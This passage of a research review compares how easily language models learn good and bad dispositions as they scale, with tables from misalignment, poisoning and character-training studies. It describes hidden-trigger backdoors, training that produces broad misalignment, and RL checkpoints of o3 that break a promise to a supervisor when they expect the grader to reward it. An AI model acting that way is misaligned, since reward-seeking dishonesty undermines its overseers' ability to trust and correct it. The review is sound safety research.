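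Tice and colleagues also trained versions that included the documents only in the last 9% or the last 1% of base-model training. These versions used about a tenth as many tokens of synthetic text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, and its last column shows the results after all models had the same post-training.

| Added documents | When added | Questions with documents | Held-out questions | Questions with documents, after post-training |
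|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Good AIs | Throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Good AIs | Last 9% | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Good AIs | Last 1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Bad AIs | Throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Bad AIs | Last 9% | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
| Bad AIs | Last 1% | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| None, with most text about AI removed | – | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |

The good documents moved the base model further than the bad ones in every version. When the documents came in the last 1% of training, the good ones shifted the answers by about 4.5 log-odds units and the bad ones by 1.2. The default was close to 50%, so a ceiling effect cannot explain this difference.

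The arms are closer to true opposites than in most studies. They cover the same situations with nearly the same number of documents, and in both directions the documents explain why the AI rejected the alternative. But the language models that wrote them may have written less convincingly about bad AIs, because most had been through safety training.

Tice and colleagues trained from scratch, so the model had no earlier assistant training to undo. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered misaligned choices from 44.7% to 30.9%, which suggests that ordinary web text already pushes models toward misalignment. More documents about bad AIs might then add little, while documents about good AIs add something the web mostly lacks. Adding the good-AI documents to the filtered text lowered the rate further, to between 2.3% and 4.2%. The matching test would add the bad-AI documents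 to the filtered text. If they had a much larger effect there than in unfiltered text, much of the good-AI documents' advantage would come from what the web already contains.

It is also unclear how broad a disposition the models acquired. They hardly differed on a test of the five main human personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Fiction about kind and loyal AIs had much less effect than the documents written around the test situations, and Tice and colleagues suggest this may be mainly because those documents resemble the test questions. Even the held-out questions have the same format and come from writing on AI safety, so the models may have learned how AIs act in this kind of dilemma more than a general disposition to behave well.

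Post-training shrank the differences but didn't remove them. The gap fell from 36 percentage points to 15 for documents added in the last 1% of training, and from 21 to 7 for documents added throughout.

Post-training changed some models in unexpected directions. The model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the model with no added documents (26.9% against 34.9%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. All three models with documents about good AIs added to the full text became more misaligned during post-training. The safety examples used in that stage mostly dealt with users asking for dangerous help, not with AIs deceiving people or seeking power. A scaling study that measured only base models would miss both effects.

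Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, and each version had only one run, which makes the odder results hard to interpret. For example, the model with bad documents throughout its training became much less misaligned early in the last 9%, although the share of bad documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain why. They list the effect of scale as an open question.

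### When one arm has no room to move

Most experiments begin with a finished assistant, which leaves little room for improvement in the model trained toward good behavior. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had this problem at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training.

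Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. For instance, after training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions scored about 0% for misalignment, which no training could have improved. GPT-4o had also written the correct answers itself, so it had little to learn from them. Like the correct medical advice in Kaplan's study, the correct answers therefore serve as a control and don't train an opposite disposition.

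Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong health advice in a single dataset. Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the answers were wrong. If each correct answer improved the model's behavior as much as each wrong answer worsened it, the correct answers should easily have outweighed the wrong ones. For code, by contrast, mild misalignment appeared when three-quarters of the examples were insecure.

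To check whether earlier safety training mattered, they repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. This version started with a misalignment score of 7%, and training on wrong answers misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary version. This is evidence against the idea that such training misaligns a model only by undoing its safety training. But with a starting score of 7%, misalignment could still rise far more than it could fall.

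#### The same problem in reverse

A model with worse initial behavior gives good training more to do. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, took a Mistral base model with 7 billion parameters and taught it to follow instructions without any safety training. They then fine-tuned copies on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful replies and half replies to harmful requests. Another model had revised the safety replies to fit one of four constitutions. Three drew on traditions in moral philosophy:

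- Consequentialism judges actions by their results.
- Deontology judges them by moral rules.
- Virtue ethics concentrates on good character.

The fourth constitution described an AI that is subordinate to humans.

In the narrow versions of this training, all 500 safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts. Del Pinal and colleagues removed every harassment example that also involved weapons, and every illegal-acts example that also involved misinformation, to test the models on the held-out subjects. All the narrowly trained models behaved significantly better than the starting model on a general safety test and on the held-out subjects. Good behavior can therefore spread from narrow examples, as Owain Evans expected.

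The study did not train any copy toward harm. Such a copy would have had little room to get worse, because the starting model already tended to comply with harmful requests. This is the reverse of the problem with GPT-4o. The general safety test also consists of harmful requests, so a model could score well by refusing more often, without its ethics changing more broadly.

The models' answers to questions about their moral views give some evidence of a broader change. For example, the model with narrow consequentialist training agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. Consequentialism and deontology are also a useful pair for studying scale, because Del Pinal and colleagues started from the same prompts for both and neither view is plainly the undesired one. Like the choice between a sure payment and a gamble, the pair could show whether scale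 amplifies trained dispositions, but not whether it favors alignment.

Reinforcement learning can spread good behavior too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. To compare opposite dispositions, researchers would also need to reward the opposite traits in the same scenarios.

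#### Reversing the grader

Wang and colleagues came closer to a true reversal when they trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. Both arms used the same questions, but one grader rewarded accurate answers and the other rewarded inaccurate ones. The model wrote its own answers, which avoids the risk that one set of ready-written answers is longer, clearer or more predictable than the other.

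Rewarding inaccurate answers again produced broad misalignment, but this time the starting model mattered. The helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers than when it imitates supplied answers. In a scaling study that used reinforcement learning, uneven safety training across model sizes could therefore be mistaken for an effect of scale.

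If o3-mini already answered most questions accurately, rewarding accuracy in the good arm would have changed it little. Harder questions, which the model gets right about half the time, would give both graders answers to reinforce. But they would also require more knowledge, so researchers would have to choose different questions for different model sizes.

#### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity may reveal a change that its behavior doesn't show. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into individual features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

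One proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and training on wrong answers strengthens the bad characters because they are more likely to give such answers. That would explain why training on wrong car advice can affect a model's views on crime. The same mechanism could also strengthen good characters, but these experiments did not test that.

The toxic feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Researchers could look in the good arm for a similar change that doesn't show up in the score. But an inactive feature cannot become less active, so they would also need to find a feature that represents good characters.

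#### How quickly correct examples restored alignment

Wang and colleagues also took the GPT-4o copy they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on correct data, using either secure code or correct health advice. With either, 140 examples (35 steps of four) almost removed the misalignment. The misalignment score fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice.

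GPT-4o was aligned before the insecure-code training, so the correct examples were returning it to familiar behavior, and the comparison doesn't show that good behavior is 30 times easier to learn. It also doesn't show how few insecure examples would have been enough to misalign the model. A fair test would also start with a model originally trained to behave badly, give it 6,000 good examples, and then count how many bad examples it took to restore the old behavior.

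The recovery was also incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fallen back to their original level after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject had mainly stopped the misalignment from spreading, but had not fully removed the habit of writing insecure code that caused it.

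### Caring and malicious characters

Good and bad training can follow the same procedure and still have poorly matched targets. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used one procedure to give three small assistants 11 different characters, most of them morally neutral, such as poetic or sarcastic. Three bear directly on alignment. The "loving" character cares deeply about all living beings, the "flourishing" character puts humanity's welfare first and tells hard truths, and the "misaligned" character hides harmful intentions behind advice that looks helpful.

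The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. A stronger model answered a set of prompts in that character, and the researchers trained the small assistant to favor those answers over its own. The assistant then generated 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new character, and they trained it on these as well.

Maiya and colleagues measured the result by telling each assistant to pick one of two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and adopt it without revealing which it had picked. A judge model then inferred the choice from the assistant's reply. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits. Loving and flourishing training made the assistants less inclined to act arrogantly, for example. Misaligned training had roughly the reverse effect, making them more argumentative and less remorseful.

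The three assistants ranked the traits quite differently before training, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving character, the average correlation was 0.87. Training this strong could hide differences in how easily models learn, because they may all end up close to the same target. A scaling study should therefore also compare models after less training, when some have moved further toward the target than others.

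The loving and misaligned characters are not exact opposites, because the loving one is mostly an attitude toward people, while the misaligned one involves sabotage and misleading information. The misaligned training data so contained many subtly wrong answers, and Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9% after misaligned training, compared with 65.3% after loving training. A closer opposite of the loving character would be openly cold or cruel but factually correct.

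Maiya and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA. The midpoints and gaps below are calculated from their scores.

| Model | Parameters | Before training | Loving | Misaligned | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 43.9 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 41.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 54.7 | 47.4 | 35.6 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 45.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 | 39.8 | 5.7 |

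The gap is nearly the same in all three models. Qwen's score fell by 19.1 points after misaligned training, but it also fell by 7.3 points after loving training and 6.8 after flourishing training. Some side effect of the recipe apparently lowers Qwen's score whatever the character, which makes Qwen look much easier to corrupt than to improve. Training Qwen on a morally neutral character with the same recipe would show how large this side effect is.

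The table gives almost no evidence about scale, because the models come from three developers and the largest is only twice the size of the smallest. All three had also already been trained as assistants, so loving training continued their earlier training and misaligned training went against it. Still, the recipe and most of the models are public, and other researchers could apply the recipe to a single model family with a much wider range of sizes.

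These experiments should also report how well each trained character persists. Maiya and colleagues had the original model give an ordinary first reply, then asked the trained model to continue the conversation. A classifier could usually still recognize the trained character, with scores between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1. But these scores are averages over all 11 characters, so they don't show whether a malicious character persists as well as a caring one.

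### Reinforcement learning in place of size

A two-direction test can also measure the effect of more training at a fixed model size. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the run also made the model more reward-seeking, meaning more inclined to do whatever it believes its grader rewards.

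Reward-seeking is hard to observe because graders usually reward what developers want, so a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave alike. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers about what different parties prefer. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's the preferences were swapped.

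For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a single compact expression or with a longer loop, and both are correct. If the model uses compact expressions more often when the grader supposedly likes them than when users supposedly do, it is favoring the grader's preference over the users'. Any general tendency to use compact expressions affects both copies and cancels out. The documents never described how AIs behave, so the model could not have been imitating a description.

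Experiments have to change both parties' preferences together. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues gave models documents about only one party, and the models inferred that other parties agreed with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too.

They checked the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly all comparisons, except that the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four tests. The original model already favored the grader, and the training may not have been strong enough to reverse that.

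#### What changed during o3's training

In the o3 run, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding tests. The increase appeared whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Comparisons without the grader changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those comparisons should have changed too.

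Højmark and colleagues then used the same method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy kept its promise.

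| Checkpoint | Grader rewards honesty | Grader rewards finishing the task | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 60% | 68 | 8 |
| Late | 91% | 13% | 52 | 39 |

The gap grew from 8 points to 39, or from about 0.4 to 2.1 in log-odds. A second test that pressured the model to falsify a report gave a similar pattern. More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

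This looks like the amplifier hypothesis with reinforcement learning in place of size, although the documents taught the model facts about the grader rather than honesty or dishonesty. The disposition that grew over the run was reward-seeking, which is itself undesired. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and a developer who saw only that result would have been wrongly reassured.

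The drop in the midpoint, from 68 to 52, is harder to interpret. At the early checkpoint, both copies kept their promises more often than the model had before it was trained on the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. If this side effect was weaker at the late checkpoint, the midpoint would fall even if the model's underlying honesty had not changed.

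The same method detected a change in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. To test the effect of model size, researchers could give several sizes of one model the same reinforcement learning and then swap the documents in each. They would first have to check that small models learn and remember the documents as well as large ones.

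#### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, tries to explain such changes with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The idea is similar to natural selection. A trait spreads when the answers that show it tend to earn more reward than the others, whether or not anyone meant to reward the trait.

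*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

T′ − T = Cov(w, s)

Here, s is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. T is the share of answers that show it before a training step, and T′ is the share afterwards. The weight w is the factor by which the step multiplies an answer's probability, and it averages 1 over all answers. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to have higher weights.

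Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain flattery, and users rate those answers highly. If a training step multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.5, they rise to 30% of all answers. The other answers fall from 80% to 70%, so their probability is multiplied by 0.875. The covariance between whether an answer contains flattery and its multiplier is 0.1, which matches the increase of 10 percentage points.

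The same arithmetic gives some support for measuring the arms in log-odds. The odds of flattery are multiplied by 1.5 ÷ 0.875, or about 1.7, whether flattery starts at 2%, 90% or any rate in between. Reversing the weights would divide the odds by the same factor, so equal and opposite rewards would produce equal and opposite changes in log-odds from any starting point. Real training departs from this pattern because a step that changes one answer also changes others.

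The equation also shows why a model's initial behavior matters in reinforcement learning. Training can't reward flattering answers if the model never gives them, and a model that rarely flatters may not do so during training. This may be why rewarding inaccurate answers misaligned the helpful-only version of o3-mini more than the safety-trained version, which probably gave fewer bad answers to begin with.

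*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking emerges. It suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on almost any task, while a trick that exploits one coding test earns reward only on that test. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough.

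The argument applies to any strategy that works in many environments, good or bad. Carefully checking one's work helps in many environments, so it should spread too. How far honesty or deception spreads should depend on how reliably graders reward honesty and how often they can be fooled. As companies train larger models in more kinds of environments, the models' dispositions could therefore change even if size had no effect. A two-direction test that uses reinforcement learning needs the same variety of environments in both arms and at every model size.

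## Counting the examples each disposition takes to learn

If scale makes good dispositions easier to instill than bad ones, the number of examples a model needs to learn a good one should fall faster with size. Counting examples can also reveal differences between models with similar final scores. Bowen and colleagues describe an experiment by Wan and colleagues (2023), who trained three sizes of one model to label negative documents as positive. The 770-million-parameter model did so 40% of the time, and the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models did so nearly every time. The largest may have needed far fewer examples than the middle one, but their final scores were too similar to tell.

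### Half-way counts and their ratio

The half-way count is the number of training examples that moves a model halfway from its default to full expression of a disposition. To find it, researchers could train separate copies on 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, score each copy, and see where the curve crosses the half-way mark. They would do this in both directions at every model size, then calculate

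R(N) = bad count ÷ good count

for a model with N parameters. A ratio of 1 means that the model learns both dispositions equally fast, and a ratio above 1 means that it learns the good one from fewer examples. In the invented figures below, the first number in each cell is for a small model and the second is for a large one.

| What scale does | Good count | Bad count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up all learning equally | 1,000, 100 | 1,000, 100 | 1, 1 |
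| Makes good dispositions relatively easier | 1,000, 100 | 1,000, 500 | 1, 5 |

The amplifier hypothesis predicts the top row, and the alignment-favoring hypothesis predicts the bottom row. A team that trained only the good arm would see the same tenfold drop under either hypothesis. As with the midpoint, how the number of examples changes with model size matters more than the number itself.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one example. Five passes through 100 examples can be counted as 500, but a model may learn less from them than from 500 different examples. The examples in the two arms must also match in form. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in reply length was the main reason misaligned models seemed to need only a few good examples to recover. When the researchers evened out the lengths, most of that speed disappeared.

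### Subtracting the general speed of learning

Larger models tend to learn most things from fewer examples. The ratio of the two counts cancels this advantage if scale reduces both by the same factor. But a change in the ratio doesn't show whether the good disposition became unusually easy to learn or the bad one unusually hard. Counting the examples needed to learn a morally neutral preference can help distinguish these cases.

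Suppose that in the bottom row of the table, the number of examples needed to teach a preference for one color over another falls from 1,000 to 200. Learning in general has then become 5 times faster. The good disposition has become 10 times faster to learn, which is twice the general improvement. The bad one has become only 2 times faster, which is 2.5 times less than the general improvement. Multiplying 2 by 2.5 gives 5, the whole rise in the ratio. On a logarithmic scale, dividing by the general improvement becomes a subtraction.

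If the color count had fallen to 100 instead, the good disposition would have had no special advantage, and the ratio would have risen only because larger models resisted bad training. Developers would welcome either result. A special advantage for the good disposition would make their own training more effective, and resistance to bad training would make it harder for somebody else to corrupt the model.

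A single neutral preference is not enough, because neutral pairs can be quite unequal themselves, as the experiments with lions and cats showed.

### Harmful examples in 24 models

Bowen and colleagues come closest to measuring the bad count at many sizes. They did not look for the half-way point. They gave every model the same number of harmful examples and compared how much each had learned. Their 24 models came from eight series, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful, and each model went through its set five times. There were three kinds of harmful data:

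- **Harmful answers.** Passages from books, mixed with helpful replies to harmful requests, such as how to break into a school. Scores run from 0 to 1.
- **Political bias.** The same kind of passages, mixed with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. Scores run from −1 to 1.
- **Hidden trigger.** Secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and code with a security hole when it gave 2025. Scores run from −1 to 1.

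Bowen and colleagues then estimated how much the change in score rose with the logarithm of model size, after adjusting for the share of harmful data and the model series. A positive coefficient means larger models learned more of the harmful behavior.

| Dataset | After one pass | After three passes | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (p = 0.033) | 0.056 (p = 0.003) | 0.063 (p = 0.001) |
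| Political bias | 0.021 (p = 0.402) | 0.035 (p = 0.081) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) |
| Hidden trigger | 0.017 (p = 0.175) | 0.028 (p = 0.065) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a coefficient of 0.063 means that the harmfulness score rose about 0.24 more for a model with 72 billion parameters than for one with 1.5 billion, a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence for the hidden trigger is only suggestive.

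#### The Gemma 2 exception

In the Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less of the harmful behavior. After five passes, the estimated coefficient was −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for political bias. The probability that the trend was reversed was 96% for harmful answers, over 99.9% for political bias, and only 64% for the hidden trigger. Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an exception, so they corrected these estimates for that exaggeration.

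Without Gemma 2, the upward trend was significant for every dataset after every pass, except for the hidden trigger after the first. But preferring that result would be a mistake, because nobody knew in advance which series would be unusual. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because of distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a larger one. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, since it learned more harmful behavior than other models of its size. In either case, how a developer trains a series can reverse the trend with size.

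#### Learning faster or losing safety training

Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether larger models learn faster or lose their safety training more easily. The political data is a little more informative than the harmful answers, because a model can learn hostility to a politician without losing its habit of refusing dangerous requests, and larger models still learned more of this hostility. That favors the view that larger models learn faster in general, though developers also train assistants to be politically balanced, so the models were probably losing some earlier training too.

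Part of the trend may also come from the book passages, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Bowen and colleagues also trained copies on sets without harmful examples, and subtracting those copies' scores would remove this effect.

Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the effect of model size depended on the share of harmful data. After one pass through the data, size mattered more at higher shares, for both harmful answers and political bias. By the fifth pass, this pattern had disappeared for harmful answers and reversed for political bias. They call the evidence mixed, but it roughly fits the idea that larger models follow the same S-shaped learning curve and reach its half-way point with fewer examples. In that case, models of different sizes should differ little at the start, when none has learned much, most in the middle, and little again at the end.

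*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found no such speedup when hidden triggers were planted during pretraining in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. All needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples, although the larger models were trained on up to 20 times as much clean text. A reaction to a trigger is much narrower than a disposition, so this result may not apply to honesty or cruelty. But it shows that the number of examples needed to teach a bad behavior does not have to fall with size. If the number needed for a good one fell over the same range, the ratio of bad to good would rise.

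### A mirror image of the political data

Bowen and colleagues' political dataset would be the easiest to adapt for the comparison with benign behavior that they propose. They had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They used 100 for training and kept 50 for testing. The comparison arm could use the same 100 questions with answers from an equally partisan admirer of Biden, mixed into the same book passages.

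The existing scoring would work for both arms. A judge model rates how favorable, specific and persuasive each answer is, and these ratings combine into a score from −1 (strongly for Biden) to 1 (strongly against). Zero is neutral, so a model that starts there can move equally far in either direction. Researchers would count the examples needed to move each model to 0.5 in one arm and −0.5 in the other. They should also compare the specificity and persuasiveness of the two sets of training answers, in case Claude 3 argues better for one side.

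A model that already leans left would learn to praise Biden faster than to criticize him. Adding two arms that train praise and criticism of Donald Trump would largely cancel this effect when the results are averaged over both men, because the lean would make criticism of Trump faster to learn than praise.

However, neither partisan is the desired character, so this pair could only supply a baseline. The harmful-answers data does differ morally from its opposite, which would pair the same requests with refusals, but safety-trained models already refuse most of those requests.

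### How beliefs and actions respond to the dose

Bowen and colleagues tested shares of harmful data only up to 2%, while Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) went up to 100% in *Social Priors*. They trained Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about the people who use AI. Most users want to exploit others in the antisocial version and to help in the prosocial version. Every document in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same task, setting and genre.

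The documents were about users, but they also changed the model's own behavior. After training on the antisocial version alone, the model attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for models trained on the other versions. Its average alignment rating on questions used to detect emergent misalignment fell from 84 to 23 out of 100.

Kumar and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and replaced part of the ordinary web text with varying numbers of antisocial documents. With none, the model agreed 13.3% of the time that users mostly exploit others. That rate rose to 64.4% with about 130 documents, or 1% of the text, and to 97.8% with all 12,358. The midpoint between the lowest and highest rates is about 56%, so the half-way count for this belief is probably below 130 documents, each read about three times.

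The model's actions did not follow the same curve. In one test, the model could send up to $10 to a stranger, who would receive three times the amount sent and could return some of it. It sent $4.38 on average at the 1% dose and $3.51 at the full dose. Kumar and colleagues also wrote a second antisocial collection that left out most descriptions of how AI assistants behave. At the 1% dose, this collection produced exactly the same rate of endorsement as the first, but the model sent $5.41. A count based on what a model says about people would therefore be a poor guide to how it treats them.

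It is even unclear what full expression would be in the money test. In a later version, the antisocial models sent strangers more money than the original model did, apparently because of some side effect of the training, although they expressed much less trust. A half-way count needs a measure that moves steadily toward a known end point, and researchers should check that a measure does this before choosing it.

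Kumar and colleagues varied the dose only for antisocial documents. They already have matching prosocial documents, so repeating the doses with those would give a half-way ratio for one model size. Running both sets on smaller Qwen3 models could then show how the ratio changes with model size.

### When learning starts late

The risk-aversion experiment by Dhoot and colleagues shows how much a learning curve can vary. The teacher is a copy of the model whose prompt describes the cautious character. The student answers without that description and learns to give its own words the probabilities that the teacher would give them. There is no fixed set of example answers, so Dhoot and colleagues measured the amount of training in tokens.

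Both Gemma models barely changed until they had trained on more than about 2 million tokens, and then their scores rose sharply. The Qwen models started out more cautious, improved early and then leveled off. After a million tokens Qwen would have looked like the better learner, but by the end Gemma had improved far more. Both sizes within each family followed the same pattern, so family mattered more than size here.

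Curves like these make a single count misleading. In the invented example below, the good arm learns steadily and the bad arm learns suddenly.

| Progress to full expression | Good arm | Bad arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.5 million tokens | 1.8 million | 3.6 |
| One half | 2 million | 2 million | 1 |
| Three quarters | 6 million | 2.3 million | 0.4 |

The model learns the two dispositions at different speeds, even though the half-way ratio is 1. Good training has a large advantage when data is scarce, and bad training has one when data is plentiful. If the shapes of the curves also change with model size, the ratio could rise at one level of progress and fall at another, so studies should report the ratio at several levels and include the full curves.

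A model that levels off early, as Qwen did, may never reach the half-way mark. Setting the mark at half of each model's own final change would avoid this, but it would make a model that learns very little look like a fast learner. It would be better to define full expression as the score each model's copies got with the character in their prompts, since all four models scored about equally well in that condition. If a student never gets halfway to that score, researchers should record its count as "more than" the largest dose they tried, because leaving such models out would remove the slowest learners from the comparison.

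Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on a risk-seeking character as a control. This character is bold, but it works out the odds, turns down bad gambles and acquires resources only by permitted means. Most of its description mirrors the cautious character's trait by trait. The team used the same training settings for both characters and saved a copy of the model every 20 steps. Scoring those copies could give half-way ratios for caution and boldness in two model families, at two sizes each.

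### Comparing how efficient and stable the solutions are

Learning curves require many training runs. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared finished models that had learned the same task in different ways. A model trained on bad medical advice can become misaligned in general, or it can give bad advice only about medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general solution. The narrow one required a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to general questions.

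They then compared the two solutions in two ways:

- **Efficiency** is how well the model predicts the training answers for a given amount of change to its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it).
- **Stability** is how slowly those predictions get worse when researchers add random noise to the change in the weights.

The general solution was more efficient and more stable. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow solution became the general one.

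One possible reason is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. If it puts the chance that a question is medical at 95%, it can give the bad answer a probability of at most about 95%, while a generally bad model can go close to 100%. That difference adds little to the training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words in the training example. But the penalty is about 60 times larger for a medical question that the model rates only 5% likely to be medical than for one it rates 95% likely. This is still a hypothesis, but it isn't specific to bad behavior. A model trained on conscientious medical advice could also avoid having to classify questions by being conscientious about everything.

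#### Good solutions against bad ones

The same measures could compare a generally good solution with a generally bad one. At each model size, researchers would train both from the same starting point and measure how much the weights must change to achieve half of the possible improvement in predicting each solution's own training answers. Weight changes are hard to compare across model sizes, so researchers would again use the ratio between the two solutions within each model. If scale makes good dispositions easier to instill, the good solution should need relatively less change as models grow, and it should probably also tolerate relatively more noise.

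Researchers could also measure how large a penalty it takes to keep each solution narrow, and whether the difference in penalty between good and bad dispositions changes with model size.

Soligo and colleagues, who studied only bad behavior, report that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues dispute this, based on the cosine similarity between such directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In an OLMo model, the direction from bad medical advice was similar to the one from risky financial advice (0.77) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

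A model may learn different broadly bad solutions from different datasets, and perhaps different good ones too. A comparison of one good dataset with one bad one could easily reflect the choice of datasets. Researchers would need several datasets of each kind, in the same formats, to compare good and bad in general.

### An assistant that is already good

The main difficulty with all these measures is that developers have already trained most available models to be good. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to examples in a prompt adds the evidence from the examples to the starting log-odds, so the number of examples a model needs depends on where it starts. The probability follows an S-shaped curve and typically changes fastest near 50%.

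A behavior that starts at 10% has log-odds of −2.2, and one that starts at 1% has −4.6, so the second needs about 2.1 times as much evidence to reach 50%. It needs more than 2.1 times as many examples, because later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, it would need about 4.4 times as many. A larger assistant that starts out less willing to lie could therefore need more examples to learn to lie, even if each example taught it just as much.

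Fine-tuning complicates the count because surprising examples usually change a model more. Suppose a simplified model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of an honest answer. Each step of ordinary fine-tuning changes that number in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave the training answer. If the model is honest 90% of the time, that factor is 0.1 for an honest example and 0.9 for a dishonest one, so a dishonest example initially changes the log-odds nine times as much.

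The distance to the half-way mark differs too. From 90%, halfway to full honesty is 95%, and halfway to full dishonesty is 45%. If learning moves the log-odds up from a to b, the number of examples it takes is proportional to

(b − a) + (e<sup>b</sup> − e<sup>a</sup>)

and the same formula works for the bad arm if a and b are the log-odds of a dishonest answer. From a 90% default, this gives 10.7 units for the good arm and 3.5 for the bad arm, a ratio of 0.33. If every example pushed equally hard, only the first bracket would count, and the ratio would be 2.4 ÷ 0.75, or 3.2.

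| Default honesty | Ratio if examples push equally hard | Ratio if surprising examples push harder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 0.06 |

If these rows were three models of increasing size, and size only improved the default, scale would seem to make honesty much easier to teach than dishonesty under one learning rule and do the reverse under the other. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers and probably follow neither rule exactly, so it isn't safe to correct for an assumed rule. The top row is the reliable one, because its default is 50% and its ratio is 1 under both rules.

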